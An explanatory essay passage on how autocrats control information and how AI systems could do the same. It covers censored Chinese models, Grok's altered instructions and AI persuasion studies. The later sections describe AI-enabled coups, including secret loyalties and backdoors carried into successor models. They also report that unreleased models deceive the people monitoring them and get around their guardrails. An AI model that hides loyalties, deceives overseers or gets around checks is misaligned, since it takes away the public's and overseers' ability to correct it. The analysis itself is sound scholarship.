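Sergei Guriev, an economist, and Daniel Treisman, a political scientist, argue in *Informational Autocrats* (2019) that many recent dictators have survived by making people think well of them. This differs from preference falsification, in which people secretly dislike the regime but hide it. In their account, the public wants a competent leader but can judge competence only indirectly, from living standards and the news. A smaller group is better informed. An incompetent ruler can stay in office if he buys that group's silence or censors it, and gives everyone else good news. He avoids open violence if he can, because having to shoot protesters would make him look incompetent.

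Guriev and Treisman report that dictators who took power in recent decades have killed and imprisoned fewer opponents than earlier ones did. They also find that these dictators' speeches sound more like those of democratic politicians, with more about the economy and fewer threats. Both findings fit the theory. But a regime so secure that nobody challenges it would also kill fewer people, so we can't tell from the decline alone whether its people are deceived, content or afraid.

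A secretive institution is probably more comfortable when people think it is competent, because they don't look for ways to remove it and it has fewer plots to worry about. They may be right about its competence, but they base their opinion on evidence that the institution selected.

### What Chinese censors delete

The largest body of evidence on what a censoring government fears comes from China. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts built software that downloaded social media posts before censors had read them, then checked later to see which had disappeared. During the first half of 2011, they collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics from 1,382 websites. At the time, censors did most of their work by hand, and a single site might employ up to a thousand of them (language models could now do much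 of the reading). In three cases the researchers followed closely, the censors made most of their deletions within 24 hours.

Censors deleted about 13% of posts overall. The researchers had sorted topics in advance by how politically sensitive they seemed, but this predicted little about deletion. Censors deleted 16% of posts on low-sensitivity topics, 17% on medium ones and 24% on high ones. The type of event being discussed was a much better predictor. The researchers found 87 sudden bursts of discussion, identified the event behind each, and compared the share of posts deleted during the burst with the share deleted outside it. When the event could bring people together, such as a protest or the arrest of someone who had organised one, the share deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst. It was 1 point lower for government policies and 4 points lower for other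 news. Two people who classified the events independently agreed on 86 of the 87, so the result does not depend much on one person's judgement of what counts as collective action.

Some of the deleted posts had little to do with opposition. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour spread in Zhejiang province that iodised salt protected against radiation, and people rushed to buy it. The censors deleted many of the posts spreading the rumour, more often from local websites than national ones. They also deleted local posts that praised Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner whom the central government supported, probably because he had a record of organising people. They left up harsh criticism of leaders and policies, but deleted criticism of themselves at high rates, along with pornography.

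Posts about protests differ from other posts in many ways, so the same team ran an experiment, published as *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts 2014). According to PDEL's project summary, assistants in China and the United States opened 200 accounts on 100 sites and wrote 1,200 posts, assigning the different types of post to accounts at random. The team also set up its own social media site and contracted with Chinese firms to see how censorship worked from the inside. In *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship*, a talk on both studies, King reported the same pattern: sites routinely published criticism of the state, while censors were much more likely to remove posts with the potential for collective action, whether they supported or opposed the government.

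This is roughly what we would expect from the regime-change game. A post about a crowd in the next town shows readers that others are already acting, while a post about corrupt officials shows only that one more person is angry. Kuran's theory fits less well, because thousands of open complaints ought to show people that their neighbours are unhappy too. Perhaps complaints about many separate grievances don't produce a shared plan. The censors may also have misjudged the danger, since the studies show what they deleted but can't show whether the deletions kept anyone in power.

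The researchers also couldn't see what people were too frightened to write, or what the police dealt with by arresting the author. King and colleagues concede that the government probably cares most about these unseen discussions. Criticism of the top leadership may be rare online because people know it is dangerous to post.

### Uncensored news that few people read

People may not read forbidden news even when they can get it, which suggests that censorship does more than block supply. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave some of them free tools for reaching the uncensored internet. Access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information.

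For four months, some of the students with access could also earn $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. After the payments stopped, this group still spent 3.4 minutes a week more on leading foreign news sites than students who had only been given access, according to Lantern, an online digest of research on censorship. By the end, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month of their own money to keep the service, so they wanted the information once they knew what it was like.

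Lantern reports that access and encouragement together also changed students' minds, moving the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile across all the outcomes measured. These students became more sceptical of the government's performance, more pessimistic about the economy and more likely to plan graduate study abroad. This is a substantial shift for such a cheap intervention, but it falls short of making people rebel, and planning to leave a country is a way to avoid contesting who runs it.

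Chen and Yang found that the students passed on only a little of what they learned to others. They calculated from a simple model that China's censorship could survive even if a large number of citizens gained uncensored access. Yang told the American Economic Association that people need to be told where to look. Curiosity does little to protect people from a secretive institution if they don't know there is something to find.

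Even a student who read the foreign news every day read it alone. She might have concluded that the government was doing badly, but she had no particular reason to think that others had concluded the same, or that they knew she had. People's knowledge of each other's views matters as much for coordination as the news itself.

### The price of a television channel

Peru in the 1990s had elections, a private press and courts that were independent on paper. Vladimiro Montesinos, the head of its secret police, kept President Alberto Fujimori in office by bribing politicians, judges and the press. He kept receipts and filmed his meetings, and *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the bribes he paid.

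Montesinos paid most of the politicians between $5,000 and $20,000 a month, and most senior judges between $5,000 and $10,000. He paid the owners of Channel 4, the most popular television station, $1.5 million a month. One of his associates said at a meeting, "If we do not control the television we do not do anything." In total, television cost him more than $3 million a month. A majority in Congress cost less than $300,000 and the judges perhaps $250,000, though the judges' figure is partly a guess because many of their payments are missing from the records.

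McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government. They think the channel owners' bribes were large partly because the owners were already rich and a few thousand dollars would not have impressed them, but that bargaining power is a better explanation. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so Montesinos needed ten more for a majority. With 69 opposition members to choose from, he could refuse anyone who asked too much. He bribed twelve to switch parties and five to stay where they were and inform for him. On the Supreme Court he needed three of the five judges. But he needed every popular television channel, because any one of them could broadcast what the others had agreed to hide.

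The other explanation is the coordination problem. A citizen who learns of a government crime may do nothing, because she doesn't know whether others have heard. Television reaches millions of people at once, and each viewer knows that the others are watching, so what it broadcasts becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

The prices support this only in part. A bribe shows only the minimum value the buyer placed on what he got. Montesinos must have thought television was worth at least $3 million a month, but he may have valued the judges at more than the $250,000 he paid them. Judges also helped him control television. When Channel 2 turned against him in 1997, a compliant judge handed it to friendlier shareholders. Still, the way the regime ended suggests that McMillan and Zoido were right about television's importance.

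In September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained a tape of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, to change sides. Montesinos still had his majority, his judges and the big television channels. But he had never bought Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of viewers that belonged to the owners of the newspaper *El Comercio*. Channel N showed the tape repeatedly. The big channels then showed it too, although Montesinos had threatened them, perhaps because so many people had heard about it that keeping quiet was pointless. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. Many Peruvians had long suspected that the government was corrupt, and now they had proof and knew that everyone else had it too.

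Much of the money for these deals came from the intelligence service's secret budget, which grew at least fiftyfold between 1990 and 2000. Congress did not supervise the budget, and Montesinos did not have to justify what he spent. This is capture, the process by which an overseer comes to serve the body it oversees, and it was funded partly with money the overseers had no power to examine. Because no court would enforce illegal deals, Montesinos filmed his partners so that he could ruin anyone who betrayed him, including the President. The tapes kept the network stable, but the theft of even one could destabilize it.

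### When people notice the censorship

Montesinos preferred to buy channels because seizing them attracted attention. Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, said he had refused a $19 million bribe, and his channel had reported on Montesinos's income and on the torture of intelligence agents. The government stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship, and with it his right to own a television station. People demonstrated in Lima, the Peruvian bishops protested, and the US House of Representatives condemned the government. The backlash damaged the government and helps explain why the other owners could demand so much. But once Ivcher had lost control, Channel 2 broadcast government propaganda, and the regime lasted three more years.

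A simple calculation shows why a ruler would want to keep censorship hidden. Suppose there is serious bad news about the government in half of all months, and a free channel would report it 80% of the time. If a viewer believes the channel is free and hears no bad news this month, then by Bayes's rule the chance that there is bad news anyway is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. If she knows that the channel never reports bad news, its silence is not evidence either way, and her estimate should stay at 50%. A channel that everyone knows the government has bought is therefore nearly useless for reassuring people, though it still stops them from learning the details.

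Censorship can backfire when it blocks something people already enjoy. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied what happened when China blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of 2014. Millions of users, most with no great interest in politics, obtained software to get round the block. Many then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked years earlier, and some began to read about forbidden political subjects. The students in Beijing had free access to the same kind of material and mostly ignored it. Instagram's users probably acted differently because they had lost something they wanted.

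People can get used to visible censorship. King and colleagues found that Chinese sites often left a notice where a deleted post had been, sometimes decorated with cartoon police officers. Such notices remind people that someone is watching, which may benefit a government that no longer cares whether its people believe the news.

### What the ruler stops hearing

Controlling information also leaves the ruler himself less informed. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about what they really think. When they hide their real views, which is called preference falsification, they deceive him along with everyone else. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a mass rally in Bucharest to show that he still had popular support. The crowd began to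 boo him on live state television. He fled the next day, and a firing squad executed him within the week.

When officials are afraid to report bad news, the consequences can be far worse than a ruler losing power. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported enormous harvests because their superiors punished those who reported small ones. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Amartya Sen estimates that close to 30 million people died in the famine that followed. He writes that at its height, the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. Sen argues that a free press and an opposition would have forced the government to respond.

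Censors have a practical reason to leave complaints alone. If citizens can denounce a corrupt mayor online, the central government learns about the mayor without having to trust his reports. Several scholars cited by King and colleagues suggest that authoritarian governments may even welcome small, narrow protests, because these show which communities are unhappy. But such a government mostly learns what people dare to say in public, so it hears much more about mayors than about itself. Local officials who know that their superiors read the complaints also have a reason to suppress them.

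Spying on people gives a group only limited help in staying in power. Montesinos tapped the telephones of allies and enemies, and had 25 screens in his office showing live pictures from hidden cameras in places such as the presidential palace and Congress. He knew a great deal about what individual Peruvians were doing, but he could not observe how they would behave once they had all seen the same tape. He also dismissed the independent newspapers because their print runs were so small.

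## AI systems as the source of what people know

Vladimiro Montesinos had to buy each Peruvian television channel separately, and a small station he had never bought helped to bring him down. A company that runs an AI chatbot serves all its users from one system, so it can change everyone's answers at once. Users also get their answers in private, so someone who asks about a government crime, unlike a television viewer, doesn't know what answers others got or whether anyone else asked.

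Few people rely on chatbots for news so far. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people across the countries it surveys use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call them their main source. Weekly use for news is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Press Gazette, a trade paper for journalists, reports that it is not rising in Britain or the United States. Far more people use AI for other things. Weekly use of generative AI across six countries grew from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025. Google also now puts AI summaries in many of its search results, and people may read these without thinking of them as a chatbot's answer.

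Most people who get news from chatbots don't often click through to the original source, even by their own account. Across 27 countries, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% of all people said they always or often clicked through.

### Where an answer can change

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous collection of it, mostly from the web. Whoever fills or filters that collection influences the chatbot's answers. The developer then uses preference training, in which people or other AI systems rate sample answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. If the rating instructions favour answers that flatter a government, the model will tend to flatter it too.

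The company can intervene again when someone asks a question. It usually places its own instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's words. A separate filter can block the question or the answer. If the system searches the web, the ranking of the results determines which pages it draws on.

Outsiders can see when a chatbot's answer is blocked and which sources it cites, but not what else its filter blocks or which sources it left out. They can read the system prompt, rating instructions or training data only if the company publishes them or someone leaks or extracts them. If the company releases the model's weights, researchers can run the model without the company's filters and instructions, and any remaining slant must come from training. Otherwise, they have to ask the chatbot many questions and look for patterns.

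### State media in the training data

The Chinese government has probably changed the answers of American chatbots without controlling any of the companies that make them. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a public collection of web text called CulturaX for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Of 189 million Chinese-language documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the material.

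Commercial AI developers don't publish their training data, so researchers gave several OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the Chinese web, which suggests that the companies had trained on state media.

To test the effect of such training, the team took Llama 2, an open-weight model, and trained it further on scripted Chinese news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

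The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which, and judged the one from the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose that answer about half the time. In a further test of 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language, models tended to favour the government more in the local language where the press was less free.

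The comparison between languages is weak evidence by itself, because people who write in Chinese may simply write more favorably about China. The Llama experiment addresses that objection better, since scripted news shifted the model more than other state-controlled news on similar subjects. However, it used a small model and a training method that may differ from the companies' own. Together the studies make a fairly strong case, and the team has since replicated three of them on newer models.

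Speakers of small languages are more exposed to state influence. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web text in Uyghur. China's detention of its Uyghur minority in camps is one of the subjects that Chinese models avoid.

Waight and colleagues think most of this influence has been unintentional so far, but the influence of Russia's Pravda network looks deliberate. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get into AI training data, since it did little to attract human readers. TildeOpen's developers also made a decision about what their model's users will learn when they filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data. But they announced the filtering and gave their reasons, so anyone who disagrees can argue with them.

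### What Chinese models leave out

Since August 2023, Chinese law has required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". Companies must pass a security assessment before they release a service that could influence public opinion or has "the capacity for social mobilization". King and colleagues found much the same concern with mobilization among China's social media censors.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer 10% to 60% of the time. DeepSeek's model, the only one from 2025, refused about 36% of the time, and no American model refused more than 3%. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.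 One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

Language models often make things up, so that answer may have been an ordinary mistake. It would still have kept the user from learning who Liu was, with no sign that anything was missing, whereas a user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere.

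Pan and Xu can't prove that the law caused the refusals. But the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which wouldn't be expected if the Chinese models were simply worse or more cautious. The gap between Chinese and American models was also much larger than the gap between asking the same model in Chinese and in English, so training data can't easily explain all of it. The Chinese model that refused least came out before the law took effect, although its academic origins may also explain why it refused less.

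Other tests show that refusal rates differ a great deal between companies. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model, also put 10,030 sensitive prompts to a model from Alibaba and counted only 13 clear refusals. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models refused very often when users asked about political figures in Russian, though some apparent refusals came from models that had no information about the person.

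It is harder to say where in the system the censorship happens. Some of it is plainly a filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested R1 on 646 sensitive topics, shows DeepSeek's service returning the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that R1's censorship carries over to models distilled from it (trained on its answers), which suggests that part of it comes from R1's own training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which uses access to the models' weights, identifies a pattern of internal activity in R1 and in an Alibaba model that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government, and describes a test of how far that pattern drives their answers.

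However, people can sometimes remove censorship from a model if they have its weights. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions about China. R1's answers diverged clearly from the other models' answers, but those from a copy hosted by Amazon did not. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model distilled from it that said there was. These studies used different questions, and a host or a later developer can change a model in ways that outsiders don't know about.

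The newest Chinese models have not become more open. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures whether models will write material for influence campaigns. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of those critical of China, while ten of the nineteen models tested dropped by less than ten percentage points. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, blocked 55 of 200 China-critical requests before the model could respond. Refusing to write propaganda normally counts as good behaviour, so someone who looked only at total refusals would have given the Chinese models credit for safety.

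The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and reported that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI later found that another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, repeated about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. An American agency has a motive to make Chinese products look bad, but these findings are consistent with Pan and Xu's results.

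### Grok's instructions

Chatbots can also give slanted answers without government pressure. Early on 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, began telling people about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt that broke its internal policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). After the May incident, it promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and published Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code (statement quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*,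 2025).

Because xAI had made Grok's prompt public, journalists were able to find a new instruction in early July for Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, with the addition "No need to repeat this to the user". MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* noted that xAI could also have made other changes in private.

Days later Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that an update had accidentally brought back old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours. Outsiders could not run the same system to check xAI's account of its own mistake. But the account is plausible, and it means that a few sentences were enough to change what a chatbot told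 the public.

The same month, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on divisive subjects. They could see this because Grok displayed its searches. xAI said the model had been looking for its maker's views in order to match them. If so, a chatbot may favor its owner's opinions without anyone having told it to.

### The sources behind an answer

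Searches can also slant an answer less visibly. The firm Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University asked Grok and one of OpenAI's models to recommend candidates in nearly 500 American elections. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 92% of them, drawing partly on conservative sources, while OpenAI's model leaned toward Democrats. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 cases out of 30, so its choices seem to have depended heavily on the sources it found. The researchers also noticed extra instructions, hidden from ordinary users, in some of Grok's requests more than a year after xAI began publishing its prompts.

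AI systems can favour a government's news outlets without anyone rigging how they rank sources. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) compared how often seven AI systems cited news outlets with how much traffic those outlets received. Overall, the systems showed no significant preference for state-controlled media. But when answering questions in a country's national language, they cited that country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as its commercial outlets with a similar share of traffic. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English. This may be partly because state outlets, which don't depend on subscriptions, are often free to read.

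### How well AI persuades

A group that controls a chatbot can also use it to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that tested how well AI does this. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. They discussed the proposal with an AI system or a human persuader, except for a control group, which chatted with an AI about something non-political.

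The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but the AI systems still moved people by 4.1 points more than these debaters did.

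The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that the other side had lied was also almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. These results are more worrying than the win over the debaters, because they suggest that a secretive institution's AI could defend a cover story about as persuasively as the truth.

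In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, human canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, but they had to work by text and couldn't paste in prepared answers, so they might do better face to face.

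Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither had a detectable effect on a second gift about four and a half months later. The participants were also paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes talking to a stranger about politics, which few people would do unprompted. But a group that wants to win an election or survive a crisis may need the effect to last only a week. Even a small effect that lasts for months is impressive for one conversation, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations add up.

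Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access to persuasive AI would not remove the danger. If everyone used the same few systems, the companies behind them could still decide which positions those systems argued for.

### What rival systems protect

People already compare chatbots. Musk, for example, posted screenshots of four of them answering whether America is on stolen land, according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. Grok's answer was no, ChatGPT's and Claude's were yes, and Gemini's was that it is complicated. Users can tell from such a disagreement that the answer depends on who built the system, but not which system to trust. Comparing models from different parts of the world is especially useful because the models' assessments of political figures vary with where their developers are based, as *Large language models reflect the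 ideology of their creators* found.

Comparing AI systems reveals only the slants they don't share. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese, so a Chinese speaker who checked one against the other would have found that they agreed.

People notice crude steering. Grok's users spotted both of the 2025 incidents almost at once because its replies were bizarre. But we only know about the steering that someone has caught, and omissions are much harder to catch than bizarre replies. Pan and Xu could measure omissions because they drew their questions from events that other people had already documented, but nobody outside an institution can write a test question about a secret that only the institution knows.

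AI can also help people check what others tell them. A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable, and the Reuters Institute found this especially common in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories and another in which it talked people into them, so the benefit depends on who controls the system and what they want from it.

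If one group controlled every capable AI system, users could no longer check one system's answers by comparing them with another's. Even if the products had different names and manners, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than a single answer. Using AI to check claims would also fail, because the group would supply the checker. Users would still notice a rant like Grok's, but they would have no competitor to switch to, so the group would have less reason to apologise or publish anything. The effect of a single conversation would presumably still fade, but the group could repeat its message every day, with no rival system to contradict it.

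People would still know what they could see for themselves or learn from each other. They would also keep any model weights they had already downloaded, which the group could not alter. An old model might still give an accurate account of Tiananmen Square, but it would have no information about what the group did last month.

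## How AI could let a small group take power and keep it

The Scottish philosopher David Hume was surprised by how easily a few people govern many. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), he observed that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. He thought this was true even of tyrants. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead the Mamluks, the soldiers who enforced his rule, "like men, by their opinion".

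Censorship and propaganda help a ruler manage those opinions. AI might let him ignore them, by doing the work that rulers have always had to persuade or pay other people to do.

### The people a ruler needs

In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government imprisoned him, and other officers obeyed. Two years later, during a coup in Moscow, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. One refusal rarely decides the outcome, but a plotter can't know in advance how many people will refuse.

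Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The plotter can't improve these odds much by asking the commanders beforehand, because any of them might report him. If ten copies of one AI system command the units instead, they will probably all obey or all refuse. The plotter can test the order on a spare copy in private, and if it refuses, he can retrain it and try again.

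Officials and researchers can also refuse to cooperate. An official can delay a policy or warn a journalist, and a weapons laboratory stops producing new weapons if its scientists resign. These people mostly work on computers, so AI will probably replace many of them before it replaces infantry, which would require large numbers of drones or robots.

The regime-change game shows what happens as this work passes to machines. In that game a regime falls if the share of people attacking it is at least θ. Let the people be those who keep the regime running, and let attacking mean refusing to work. Suppose the regime needs a share s of its usual work to get done, and machines do a share m of that work. If a share A of the people stop, the work that still gets done is 1 − (1 − m)A. The regime falls when this drops to s, so

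θ = (1 − s)/(1 − m)

If the regime can survive on half its usual work and has no machines, θ is 0.5. If machines do a quarter of the work, θ rises to about 0.67. Once they do more than half, θ is above 1, and the regime would survive even if every human refused.

The regime becomes safe while people could still bring it down together, because each would expect too few of the others to join in. In the game, a regime survives if its strength, θ, is greater than 1 − c, where c is what an attacker risks. If c is 0.3, the regime becomes safe when θ passes 0.7, which happens when machines do about 29% of the work.

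This calculation wrongly treats all work as interchangeable. If only forty engineers can keep the power stations running, they can bring down the government, however many drones it has. The last few indispensable workers would have the same bargaining power as Peru's television owners. People might therefore keep a good deal of influence until machines can do nearly everything, and then lose the rest quickly.

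### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how someone could exploit this. They define a coup as a small group seizing power illegally, and say that those who attempt one could include heads of government, generals and the leaders of AI companies. They identify three risk factors.

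An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or small group above the law. Such a workforce could arise without anyone planning a coup, because employers want software that does what they ask and an army wants drones that follow orders. A soldier ordered to attack protesters may refuse because courts can punish him for obeying a plainly illegal order, or because his brother is in the crowd. An AI system will refuse such an order only if somebody trained it to. A president who filled the ministries and the army with systems that obeyed him could ignore a court or cancel an election, and few people would be left in a position to stop him.

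Although this kind of loyalty is open, the orders may be secret. A human clerk who handles an illegal order is a witness to it. If only AI systems handle the order and the president classifies the record, a court may never learn that he gave it. The public may not even know which orders the systems would refuse, since the developer can keep the systems' training instructions private.

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to advance one person's or group's interests. An insider at the developer would alter the training so that the system behaved lawfully in every test but served him at the decisive moment. The company might then sell the system to the army, the police and its own competitors. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a loyalty hidden in a fairly small part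 of the armed forces might be enough to seize power.

This problem gets worse if AI systems do AI research, because a system with a secret loyalty could build the same loyalty into its successor. A single act of sabotage would then carry over from one generation to the next. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) tells a story of this kind, in which the chief executive uses a highly capable AI assistant that nobody monitors to get past the company's security and plant a backdoor in each new generation of models. Once customers have installed these models, the models help him influence public opinion and absorb his competitors through mergers that the government orders.

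Kastner's plot depends on nobody being able to see inside the company's training process. Normally, many engineers would work on a large training run, and one of them might notice something odd. If AI systems did the work, there would be fewer people to fool, perhaps almost none. For outsiders, finding such a loyalty by testing the finished system is a hard, unsolved technical problem.

Davidson and colleagues' remaining risk factor is exclusive access, meaning that a few people can use systems far better than anyone else's. The systems that matter most are those that can design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people or break into computers. These few people would have more systems as well as better ones. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reports in its problem profile *Extreme power concentration* that many people believe the leading projects will be able to run millions of superintelligent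 systems within a decade, each thinking many times faster than humans. Systems like these would make even someone of mediocre ability effective at plotting to take power.

Secrecy gives the group with the best AI system exclusive access to it. Other companies, the army and parliament can't demand to use a system, or prepare defences against it, if they don't know that it exists. Exclusive access also makes it easier to give other AI systems a secret loyalty, because the group can use the best system to tamper with them and to check that the tampering doesn't show.

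### What the companies have not released

The gap between internal and public systems already exists. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that many of their employees considered too powerful to release safely. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* says the story drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal discussions. Those discussions included debate over whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to go on training new ones at all. The headline of TRT Haber's *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip* gives the story's main claim, that both companies have systems far more advanced than any they offer the public.

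Unnamed sources can exaggerate, and people who work on a technology may overrate it. But outsiders could examine one piece of evidence. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, with help from a research version of Claude. The communities around Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, said they had verified it. This is good evidence that Anthropic had a remarkable model in-house, but, as Exame notes, it doesn't show whether the model is safe.

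The companies still release models. OpenAI released two new GPT-6 models a week before the Axios story, and it had postponed an earlier one, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. So the gap doesn't come from a policy of hoarding, and it could narrow again. The public doesn't know how wide it is because the companies decide what to say about models they haven't released.

Companies seem to have good reasons for holding the models back. According to Axios's sources, the systems have learned to get round their guardrails, and the most advanced give deceptive explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. But whenever a company withholds a dangerous model and keeps using it, the company's leaders have exclusive access to it. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded part of this, telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

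For now, a system that deceives its makers would be of little use in a coup, because the plotters couldn't rely on it either. The danger from the people in charge grows as companies learn to control their models. Outsiders would have trouble telling a company that had privately learned to do this from one that was still struggling, and both could cite safety as the reason for releasing nothing.

Members of Congress seem to have read about these models in the news like everyone else. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who responded to the article by saying Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm.

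### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control of their governments without anyone breaking the law. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed humans to work, create, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions can keep functioning while responding less and less to people's needs.

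Each step would be reasonable for whoever took it. A firm that kept its human staff would lose business to one that replaced its staff with AI. A minister who wrote her own policies would produce worse ones than colleagues who used AI. The effects would reinforce each other. Companies that grew rich from AI could lobby for rules that suited them, and a state that raised most of its money from those companies would have less reason to worry about voters. By the time people wanted to reverse this, their votes might be the only bargaining power they had left.

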